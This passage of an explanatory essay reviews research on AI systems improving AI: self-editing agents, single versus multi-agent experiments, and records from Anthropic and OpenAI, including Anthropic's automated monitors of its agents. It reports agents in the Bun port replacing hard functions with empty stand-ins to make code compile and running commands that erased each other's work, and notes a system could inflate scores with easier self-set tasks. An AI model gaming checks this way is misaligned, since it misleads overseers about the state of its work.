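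| After learning by a single learner | 43% | 37% |
| After learning by several learners | 55% | 46% |

In one test task, the agent had to find the latest signed deal with a "no-shop" clause, which stops a seller from looking for other buyers. Before learning, Qwen accepted only clauses with that heading and chose a deal from May 2025. Afterwards it also looked for headings such as "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation" and found the right deal, from June.

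Many of the gains came from correcting answers that were already nearly right. With DeepSeek, the average share of checklist items an answer satisfied rose only from 80.0 to 84.1 per cent. The skills may also not be useful outside this invented firm, since they include a guide to its files.

Copies of one model therefore did better when each learner specialised in a topic. Extra computing may partly explain the difference, because each set-up had several rounds of learning but they may not have used the same amount of computing. Zhu and colleagues also describe coordination problems of the kind Becker and Murphy discuss. Agents wait for each other, investigate the same failure twice, and make conflicting edits. Dividing the work too finely makes the duplication and conflicts worse.

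### Does a later version improve things faster?

A rising score doesn't prove that improvement is recursive, because an editor that never changes will also find better versions if it tries enough edits. A slowing rise doesn't disprove it either, since the easiest improvements usually come first.

A better test is to give an early improver and a later one the same agent to work on and the same budget. Let G(I, A, B) be the gain in score that improver I achieves on agent A with budget B. The later improver has become better at improving if

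G(I_later, A, B) > G(I_first, A, B).

Each version has to improve the same starting agent, because a weak agent is easier to improve than a strong one. The budget should be measured in money or computing rather than rounds. If a later version needs 10 rounds where the first needed 20, but each round costs three times as much, the later version spends 50% more to find the improvement.

The paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine comes close to this test with a comparison in which the original agent did all the editing. The best score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 39 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the full system. An editor that never improved therefore achieved 19 of the full system's 30 points of improvement, and the other 11 may be due to recursion. On the Polyglot tasks used during the run, the fixed editor achieved 14 of the full system's 24 points.

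But a SWE-bench run with the fixed editor cost about $10,000, less than half the cost of a run with the full system. Zhang and colleagues note that its gains had tapered off quickly, so more money might not have helped much. Without a run at the same cost, we can't tell how much of the difference came from better editing and how much from greater spending.

*Hyperagents* has the most direct test. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, froze them to prevent further improvement, and gave each one 50 rounds to improve an agent for the new task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent, given the same number of rounds, had a median gain of zero, while the evolved ones had a median gain of 0.630.

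The evolved meta agents gained almost as much, 0.620, when they started from the original task agent. The original meta agent gained only 0.100 when it started from an evolved task agent, so nearly all the benefit came from improvements to the meta agents. This is the best evidence so far that an agent can become better at improving agents in a way that carries over to a new kind of task.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the gain. The starting agents scored zero on the new task, the original one because it gave its marks in the wrong format. Much of the gain may therefore have come from fixing this error. The test also gave the meta agents the same number of rounds rather than the same budget, and an evolved meta agent can make more model calls in each round.

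The advantage shrank in a longer experiment, in which the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, the runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that began with the original. The difference was not statistically significant. If better improvers kept finding still better ones, the lead should have grown. The scores may have been close to the model's limit, since a human-designed marking agent scored 0.670. Zhang and colleagues write that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

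Weco's researchers ran what they call an ignition test, which compared the version of their agent from step 47 with the human-built agent at running the outer loop. Both started with the same research agent to improve, and each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The evolved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built agent, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion.

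The ignition test compares an evolved agent with a strong agent that people built, so even a clear win wouldn't show how much the evolved agent had improved on its own first version. The test does suggest that the evolved agent could take over the job without doing much worse.

Recursa's main results compare solvers before and after learning, but don't compare early learners with later ones. Although the runs with several learners lasted five rounds, the figures above come from the second round for DeepSeek and the first for Qwen, which gives little sign that the learners improved faster over time.

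### Faster parts of AI development

AI has also improved parts of AI development without rewriting itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to programs, tests them automatically, and builds on the best ones. It sped up one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which reduced total training time by 1 per cent. Judging by these figures, the calculation had taken only about a twentieth of training time.

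In a small loop of self-improvement, a Gemini model helped make training Gemini models cheaper, but DeepMind's staff chose the problem and the measure of success. Srikanth and colleagues group AlphaEvolve with systems that search over populations of programs, and note that people still largely design the search procedure in these systems.

The change is much larger in Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, where the company's best model made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. One agent can do the whole test, so the results are evidence that a single agent has become much better at one part of AI research.

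The Claude models went from 3 to 52 because Anthropic trained new ones, using its staff, data and computers, and not because the models rewrote themselves. The code in the test also trains only a small model. Engineers have probably already removed much of the waste from the code that trains leading models, so the same agent might speed that code up much less.

### How far these systems are single agents

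The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent but soon has dozens of versions. They are like rival designs, and the program picks some to develop further. Each version does the whole job, so this is not a division of labour in Adam Smith's sense.

The versions don't have to work at the same time either. The run on SWE-bench tested two at once and took two weeks. One agent could presumably have produced and tested the same versions one at a time in about four weeks, storing the old ones as files. The system needs a record of many attempts, which a single worker could keep.

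Some systems don't use a population. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. Live-SWE-agent is closer to one agent in the narrow sense, although it can make and test fewer changes than a two-week search.

Dividing the work between models may also matter less than it seems to. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 diagnosed the faults and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed them. Hyperagents made similar gains in coding without the separate diagnosis. At least for changes to a small scaffold, one agent can find a fault, plan a change and write the code. Recursa did better with several learners on a task with far more material to read, where dividing it up is more obviously useful. Experiments designed to compare teams of agents with single agents are needed to establish whether teams generally do better.

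None of the four systems changed the weights of its models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could one day rewrite its own training code and train a new model, but left this out because it would take too much computing. None of the systems designed a chip either. They all used models that AI companies had already trained, running on chips that other companies had made.

People also decided what counted as an improvement. This seriously limits how long any of these systems could keep improving unaided, because an agent that has solved every task in a benchmark gets no further guidance from it. Someone then has to write harder tasks and work out how to score them. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues propose that future systems should generate their own tasks as they become more capable. Such a system would also need to check that its new tasks measured something useful, or it could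 raise its score by setting itself easier ones.

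## Experiments that compare one agent with several

A team of agents can do better than one agent just because it uses more computing, which may partly explain why Recursa did better with several learners than with one. To find out whether teamwork itself helps, researchers have to give the single agent the same computing budget as the whole team. If four agents write 1,000 tokens each, the fair comparison is with one agent that writes 4,000. Most experiments so far use copies of one model, so they test whether copies that divide a job do it better than one copy working alone.

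### The designs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising the work:

- One agent alone: it plans, searches and acts in a single loop, with its whole history in view.
- Independent agents: each attempts the job without talking to the others, and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- A coordinator with helpers: one agent splits up the job, hands out the parts, and checks and combines the results.
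- Peers: the agents discuss the job in rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid: a coordinator directs the helpers, who can also talk to each other.

Agents can also organise themselves, with each one choosing its own role when it sees the task.

### What a team could gain

A team might do better than one agent for four reasons. Its members can work in parallel. One agent can check another's work. Each agent starts with a fresh working memory, free of material that no longer matters. And the agents may have different skills, because they run on different models or have learned different things.

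Workers are specialised in Adam Smith's sense only if they differ in skill, as the boys who made nothing but nails differed from other smiths. Two copies of a model given the job titles "architect" and "tester" still have the same weights, so neither has had more practice at its job than the other.

One agent can get some of these benefits on its own. It can review its own work, or write notes, clear its memory and start again from the notes, but it can't do two things at once.

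Two calculations show how teamwork can hurt or help. Suppose that five agents each do one stage of a job, and that each hand-off succeeds 95 per cent of the time. All five succeed together with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

With 20 hand-offs, the figure falls to 36 per cent. An agent working alone can make mistakes at each stage too, but it doesn't have to explain the work to anyone.

Now suppose that five agents each attempt the whole job independently, and that each has a 40 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

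1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92.

The team benefits only if someone can recognise the right answer. If it has to pick an answer at random, its chance is still 40 per cent. With an imperfect checker, the result lies in between. Suppose that the checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and that the team submits the first answer the checker accepts. Each attempt then has a 36 per cent chance of being right and accepted, a 12 per cent chance of being wrong and accepted, and a 52 per cent chance of rejection. The team submits a right answer with probability

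(1 − 0.52⁵) × 0.36/0.48 ≈ 0.72.

A single agent that made the same five attempts one after another, starting afresh each time, would have the same chance of success, but the team would finish about five times sooner. Copies of one model also make some of the same mistakes, so the true chance of success would be below 92 per cent.

### Different tasks, different results

Kim and colleagues tested the five designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which gave 260 combinations after they left out one model that was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. Every design had the same instructions and tools, and an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. The table gives the single agent's average score, and how much higher or lower two kinds of team scored relative to it:

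| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Coordinator with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Teams of peers did better than a coordinator with helpers on web searches and office tasks, and beat the single agent by 9 per cent on web searches and 6 per cent on office tasks. The average effect of teamwork across all the tasks and kinds of team was close to zero.

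Financial analysis is easy to divide into separate tasks. One helper looked at regulation and news, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations, while the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to work on these tasks one at a time and made little progress on any of them.

A single agent crafted a wall in Minecraft in three turns by looking up the recipe, putting the stone in place and making the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which all the agents could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the agents' messages to each other used up the budget.

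Independent agents work in parallel with nobody checking their results, so comparing them with a coordinated team gives some idea of what checking contributes. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the rate at which agents left out something they needed from earlier in the task was between 15.8 and 25.2 per cent for single agents, 24.1 per cent for independent agents and 8.3 per cent for teams with a coordinator. Contradictions were also less common with a coordinator. But the coordinator also divides up the job, so checking may not account for the whole difference.

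Teams can also fail in ways that a lone agent cannot. Cemri and colleagues classified 14 ways in which agent teams fail. The main groups are poor specification of the job, agents working at cross purposes, and failure to verify the result. Only the second is unique to teams, since a lone agent can also misunderstand its instructions or fail to check its answer. Kim and colleagues adapted this classification and found that the rate of misread messages and conflicting assignments was 1.8 per cent with a coordinator and 12.4 per cent in the hybrid design, which has the most complicated rules.

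The paper also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a coordinated team. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the share that single agents failed.

### When the single agent is already good

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to be counterproductive once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there is less room for improvement while coordination adds as much overhead as before. If this holds generally, fewer of today's tasks will need several agents as models improve, though people may give the models harder tasks.

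The threshold is only a rough guide. It comes from just six benchmarks, and peers still improved on the single agent in office tasks, which were well above it. The threshold term in the researchers' statistical model was no longer significant once they allowed for results on the same benchmark being related, so they call it a pattern and not a confirmed effect. The model correctly predicted the best design for 87 per cent of held-out combinations, but it explained only a little over a third of the variation in scores. The strongest models in the main experiments were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their developers have all since released much better ones.

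### The cost of coordination

Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, compared with 27.7 for a coordinated team and 44.3 for the hybrid. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of turns T taken by n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

Going from three agents to six raises the number of turns from about 24 to 69. With a fixed budget, this leaves each agent less for reasoning about the task, and Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, too little is left. Brooks described the same problem in programming teams. However, the formula fits averages over very different designs, and its predictions for larger teams are extrapolations.

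The equal budget doesn't seem to have covered all token use. Single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token as coordinated teams, although the average success rates were almost identical. The teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens in total, which may explain some of their advantage in financial analysis.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the most efficient team size by having teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total use kept rising with team size, so smaller teams used fewer tokens overall. For example, if one agent needs 100,000 tokens for a job and eight agents need 400,000, use per agent halves while total use quadruples. A team could also lower the average by adding agents that do almost nothing.

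### Information lost in messages

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) offers a mathematical reason to prefer one agent on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that team members pass on. Each message is made from C, so it can leave information out but can't add any. In symbols,

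I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Someone who has read a whole report knows at least as much about it as someone who has read only a summary. A single agent that makes the best possible use of C should therefore do at least as well as a team that relies on M. As the title says, single agents did better when both had the same budget for thinking.

The argument assumes that an agent can use everything it sees. In practice, a language model may overlook a detail in a long, cluttered history, and a short message that picks out the detail could help. So a fresh working memory can be an advantage even though it contains less.

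It also assumes that the team has no information beyond C. That is true in the Minecraft example, where every agent could see the same inventory. In financial analysis, the helpers read documents that a single agent might never have reached within its budget. In that case, their messages contain information missing from the single agent's history, and the inequality doesn't apply.

### Agents that choose their own roles

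In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared ways of organising groups of 4 to 256 agents in more than 20,000 runs. Under one arrangement, a coordinator gives every agent a role, and the agents then work in parallel. Under another, the agents take turns in a fixed order. Each one reads the earlier agents' output, chooses its own role, and may decline to contribute.

Agents did better when they took turns than when they worked with a coordinator. Another language model marked their answers for accuracy, completeness, coherence and usefulness, on a scale from 0.25 to 1. On complex tasks such as planning a company's move to a new security system, 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 when they took turns and 0.767 with a coordinator. Two other models showed similar differences. The two arrangements used almost the same number of model calls, 16 and 17, although when agents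 took turns, the later ones had more to read.

In an earlier test with eight agents, a group whose members chose their roles at the same time scored 0.503, while a group whose members took turns scored 0.724. Agents that couldn't see each other's choices often picked the same role. Dochkina thinks taking turns works because agents can see finished work instead of relying on each other's plans or intentions.

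The agents took turns, so parallel work can't explain their success. A single agent could easily copy this arrangement, which worked best for the groups, by reading the work so far, adding whatever was missing, clearing its memory and repeating this 16 times. Dochkina didn't test a single agent, so the experiment can't show whether the group did better than one agent would have with the same number of calls.

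The agents chose new roles for each task, so the roles weren't specialisation in Smith's sense either. Eight agents invented 5,006 different role names during the experiment.

Increasing the group from 64 agents to 256 made no significant difference to quality, with scores of 0.964 and 0.967. About 45 per cent of the 256 agents chose to do nothing. But these were the simplest tasks in the study, such as reviewing the security of one piece of software, and 64 agents already scored close to the maximum. The results can't show whether 256 agents would be useful on a job big enough to occupy them. All the tasks were artificial, and nobody checked whether human experts would agree with the scores.

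### A model that learns from its own team

Teamwork might also help a model improve itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Qwen3.6-27B, which is much smaller than the leading models. The same model acts as the coordinator, the helpers and the judge, and also writes the team's plan. The plan lists each helper's role, its instructions and what it must report back, along with the order in which the coordinator calls on the helpers.

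For each training task, the model tries a plan, compares the result with the best so far, and writes a new plan. It then carries out the best plan 18 times and ranks the results. The researchers take the records of the top 15 attempts, remove the plan from the coordinator's instructions, and train the model on the edited records so that it learns to work this way without being given a plan. The trained model then repeats the process. The system therefore changes its weights as well as its instructions, but people designed the training method.

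The researchers trained the model on records from eight research tasks in finance, pharmacy and robotics, and kept three other tasks for testing. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the trained model's results on the test tasks better than the original's in 53.9 per cent of judgments after one cycle and 69.9 per cent after two.

The model also seems to have become better at planning. When the original model carried out its own plans and the once-trained model's plans, the trained model's plans won 64 per cent of the comparisons. This resembles the test in which an early and a later improver work on the same agent, and is some evidence that the improvement was recursive. But the trained model had also run and judged the drafts of its own plans, so better planning may not explain the whole difference.

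The judges preferred a team's work to a single agent's in 85.1 per cent of cases. The teams had generated about 2.4 times as many tokens, so Lee and colleagues also compared ten pairs of attempts of similar length, and the judges preferred the team 80 per cent of the time. Ten pairs is a small sample, and the search had produced good plans for teams rather than for a single agent. If the advantage is real, it probably comes from checking and fresh working memories, because the helpers mostly worked in stages and all had the same weights.

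Training on team records also appeared to be more efficient. A model trained on them beat the original in 68.3 per cent of judgments, while one trained on single-agent records won 64 per cent despite processing about 1.4 times as many tokens during training. However, the team records came from eight tasks and the single-agent records from only four. On the one task in this comparison that was new to both kinds of model, the team-trained model and a model trained on a smaller set of single-agent records each won 48.3 per cent of judgments against the original. Neither therefore improved on the original there, though this is only one task.

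Results on public benchmarks were mixed. In MLR-Bench, an agent has two hours to think of an idea in machine learning, run experiments and write a paper. The average score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10 over the two cycles. The agent could call on helpers but did not in any of the 180 attempts, so the improvement came from a single agent that had trained on a team's records. Most of the improvement seems to have come from finishing more often, since the number of papers delivered rose from 31 to 50 out of 60, while the average score of a delivered paper fell slightly. Scores on two software benchmarks also fell slightly after training.

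### Teams with different skills

None of these results depend on agents with different specialities. Kim and colleagues came closest to testing that when they mixed stronger and weaker models from the same company in web searches. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator with strong helpers scored 0.42, compared with 0.32 for a team of only strong models. OpenAI's and Google's models did worse in the same arrangement. In a further trial of 13 mixed teams, those with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed groups of peers scored 2 points higher, and Kim and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the groups' stronger members.

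A strong and a weak model differ in general ability, like an experienced worker and a novice in the same trade. To test specialisation, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on chip design, for example, and another on preparing data, then compare the pair with a single copy given the same total amount of training across both tasks. Kim and colleagues suggest testing teams of models trained for different fields. Until somebody does, experiments on agents can show much about the drawbacks of coordination but little about the gain from specialisation, which Smith thought outweighed them.

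### How similar the tasks are to AI research

Some AI research is easy to divide among agents, and some isn't. Suppose a project needs 12 experiments, each lasting a day. If every experiment depends on the result of the one before, the project takes 12 days however many agents work on it. If the experiments form four independent sequences of three, four agents can finish in three days. The Minecraft task resembles the first case and the financial task resembles the second, so a developer might do best to use one agent for steps that depend on each other and several for ideas that don't.

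The experiments are too short to show how well one agent would handle a large project. An average of 4,800 tokens is only a few thousand words, which fits easily into a model's context window. The single agents therefore didn't have to work from notes and summaries, which would be their biggest problem in a project lasting months. Long projects would also be harder for teams, because more hand-offs could go wrong.

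Lee and colleagues' tasks are the closest to AI research, since the agents had to write code, run experiments and report the results. But the agents in MLR-Bench had only three ordinary processor cores and no graphics processors, so they could run only small experiments. A developer testing whether a change improves a leading model may have to wait weeks for a training run to finish. Five attempts with a 40 per cent chance of success each are then much less attractive, because each attempt is expensive and there may be no quick way to recognise the one that worked.

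## What AI laboratories' records show about who does the work

AI companies use agents on projects much longer than the tasks in these experiments. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on the share of their own research that agents do. At both companies, people direct many agents that work at once.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code accepted into the company's software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. At Google, AI generated 75 per cent of new code by April and engineers approved it, according to Tom's Hardware. These shares don't show who decided what the code should do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's report a "bait and switch" because it described faster coding under human direction rather than a system improving itself.

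In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how the company built it. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records for July, including messages on Slack, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how much of the work was automated.

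The grades come from a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. The table combines the definitions and results in Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, with the fuller description of AL5 in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

| Level | What it means | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5, fully autonomous | AI finds a problem, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it | None |
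| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | AI does less, or nothing | Less than 10% |

In February Claude had led less than 1 per cent of the work, so the change was very fast. But even at AL4 a person writes the request and supervises. The index will be too high if the Claude models that do the grading tend to overrate AI's contribution.

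The index also grades tasks separately, while a research project consists of many tasks that somebody has to choose and join together, so leading a quarter of tasks is very different from leading a quarter of projects. If Claude led 26 per cent of tasks and a project needed five tasks picked at random, the chance that Claude led all five would be 0.26⁵, or about 0.1 per cent. The true figure is probably much higher for some projects, because the tasks Claude leads are likely to be concentrated in certain kinds of work.

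More than one agent did this work. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They were presumably copies of a small number of Claude models, so they were a workforce in the middle sense of "one system", within a project that also includes the company's staff.

Anthropic has also automated much of the monitoring of its AI agents, so people supervise the work without reading most of it. One monitor checks each action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Another examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

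### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met this goal by its own measurements. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

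Over the previous six months, people had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful shorter tasks, those that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. The figure suggests that many of the successes were joint work. The agents might not have failed in every case without help, though, because a researcher may step in just to save time or to change the request.

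By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the agents as a parallel layer around the researchers, and cautions that the figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many people the agents could replace. An average of 3.1 requires very little parallel work, since one agent running day and night would count as three workdays. However, OpenAI found that a growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once, counting the helpers that agents had started themselves.

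OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of AI research, which has phases for deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output.

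Troubleshooting by AI agents seems to have reduced one division of labour between people. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failed experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions to spend the time on other improvements. Posts to one of the main support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. A researcher with an agent can apparently solve many problems that once needed a colleague with different training. One would expect this if a language model's broad knowledge weakens the reasons for specialising, although the researcher and the agent still divide the work between them.

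### How 64 agents translated Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in unusual detail how agents divided up a particular job, which the company-wide figures don't show. Jarred Sumner created Bun, which runs software written in JavaScript, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun, so improving Bun also improves a small part of the scaffold around Claude.

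Bun contained 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Memory-management mistakes had caused crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. In May 2026 Sumner had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate Bun into Rust in 11 days, using about 50 workflows, which are programs that assign tasks to agents and collect the results.

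Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then went through the program's data structures and worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Other agents reviewed their proposals, and the results went into a second guide. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

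He divided the work differently at each stage. Agents first translated the program file by file. None of the translated code worked yet, and the compiler found about 16,000 errors, which agents fixed one crate at a time (a crate is the unit of code that the Rust compiler handles at one time). They then worked through the Bun commands that crashed, one by one, and finally the test files that failed. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two reviewed it, and another applied the corrections.

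At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began running commands that hid or erased each other's unfinished changes. Giving every agent its own copy would have filled the disk. Sumner had Claude forbid the commands and then split the agents into four groups of 16, with one copy per group. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within hours.

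The job could be divided because the old program was already in files. Sumner kept its architecture, so nobody had to design new parts or decide how they should connect. The two guides covered common questions in advance, so agents translating different files could make compatible choices without talking to each other. Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, and worked equally well on the old version and the new. They made more than a million checks, which an agent could use to find out whether its part worked. In two days, the number of failing test files in Bun's automated testing system fell from 972 to 23.

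Some parts of Bun were harder to separate because they depended on each other in a circle, which Rust doesn't allow between crates. Agents had to decide where that code should go and move it before they could repair the crates one by one. A project to design a better AI would involve far more decisions like this and would have no finished program to copy.

All 64 agents used the same model, so writers and reviewers differed only in their instructions and in what they could see. A reviewer received the proposed change without the writer's reasoning and had to look for errors in it. Reviewers caught bugs in code that had compiled without errors, including one that would have freed the same piece of memory twice. A copy of a model can therefore find faults that another copy missed, at least when it starts with a fresh working memory. It is harder to know how many faults all the copies missed.

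One agent might have done the whole job, because each agent needed only the guides and a small part of the program at a time. Even if all 64 had run without a break, they would have done 704 agent-days of work, which would have taken a single agent at the same speed just under two years. On that estimate, Sumner needed many agents more to finish quickly than to supply different skills.

He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The agents' work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Willison checked his own installation of Claude Code in July and found signs that it was using the Rust version. According to Sumner, the program started 10 per cent faster on Linux, and otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. That is a good result for a translation but a modest improvement to an agent.

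### The jobs that people kept

Throughout the port, Sumner read the agents' output and had Claude change the workflows when something went wrong. He had chosen Rust, decided to translate everything at once, and ruled out a new design. At the end, he made sure the tests were really running before he accepted the new code. One supervising engineer was enough, but he had written the first version of Bun and had once translated a similar program by hand.

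His division of labour with Claude was typical. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Human specialists therefore still had an advantage, even when working with an agent trained on text from nearly every field.

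At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. At Anthropic, people also review code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become a bottleneck. If reviewers can properly check 200 changes a day, the company can add only 200 properly checked changes a day to its software, even if agents write 2,000. To add more, it can hire more reviewers, let agents do more of the reviewing, or check less carefully.

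An outside experiment suggests that judgement is harder to automate than engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach.

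METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic from inside. In a post soon afterwards, in November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the post.

### How much faster the research goes

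Agents could do most of the tasks without speeding up progress much if the remaining tasks or a shortage of computing power held it back. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, also found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

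METR gave its own estimate on 5 November, after its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

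The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

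METR and Anthropic may disagree less than the headlines suggest, because METR attributed only part of the faster pace to AI. Its rough guess was 80 per cent. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have multiplied it by

2/1.2 ≈ 1.7,

which is still less than a doubling. METR was confident that extra computing power for training couldn't explain the whole acceleration.

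HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers* reports that most of AI's effect seemed to come from helping human researchers, not from working independently, although METR saw signs that independent work would soon matter more. It also reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

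If AI had made everyone 12 times as productive, and research depended only on their work, Anthropic's progress should have sped up far more than twofold. Some of the difference may come from waiting for experiments or computing power. But people also find it hard to judge their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

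Even accurate estimates of speed can be misleading. In another survey METR (2026) also published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of the work were only 1.4 to 2 times. A person who can get a chart in a minute may ask for ten charts and need only one. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to measuring the share of work that AI does because having AI changes what work a company takes on. For example, Sumner compares the Bun port with a year's work by three engineers, but he also says that his team would never have spent the year on it and, without Claude, would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time.

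Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems, but they have had trouble keeping up with AI. In an early 2025 study, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. In a later study (METR, 2026), returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both of the later results were compatible with no effect. They may also understate the time saved, because the programmers and tasks missing from the experiment could be the ones that benefit most from AI.

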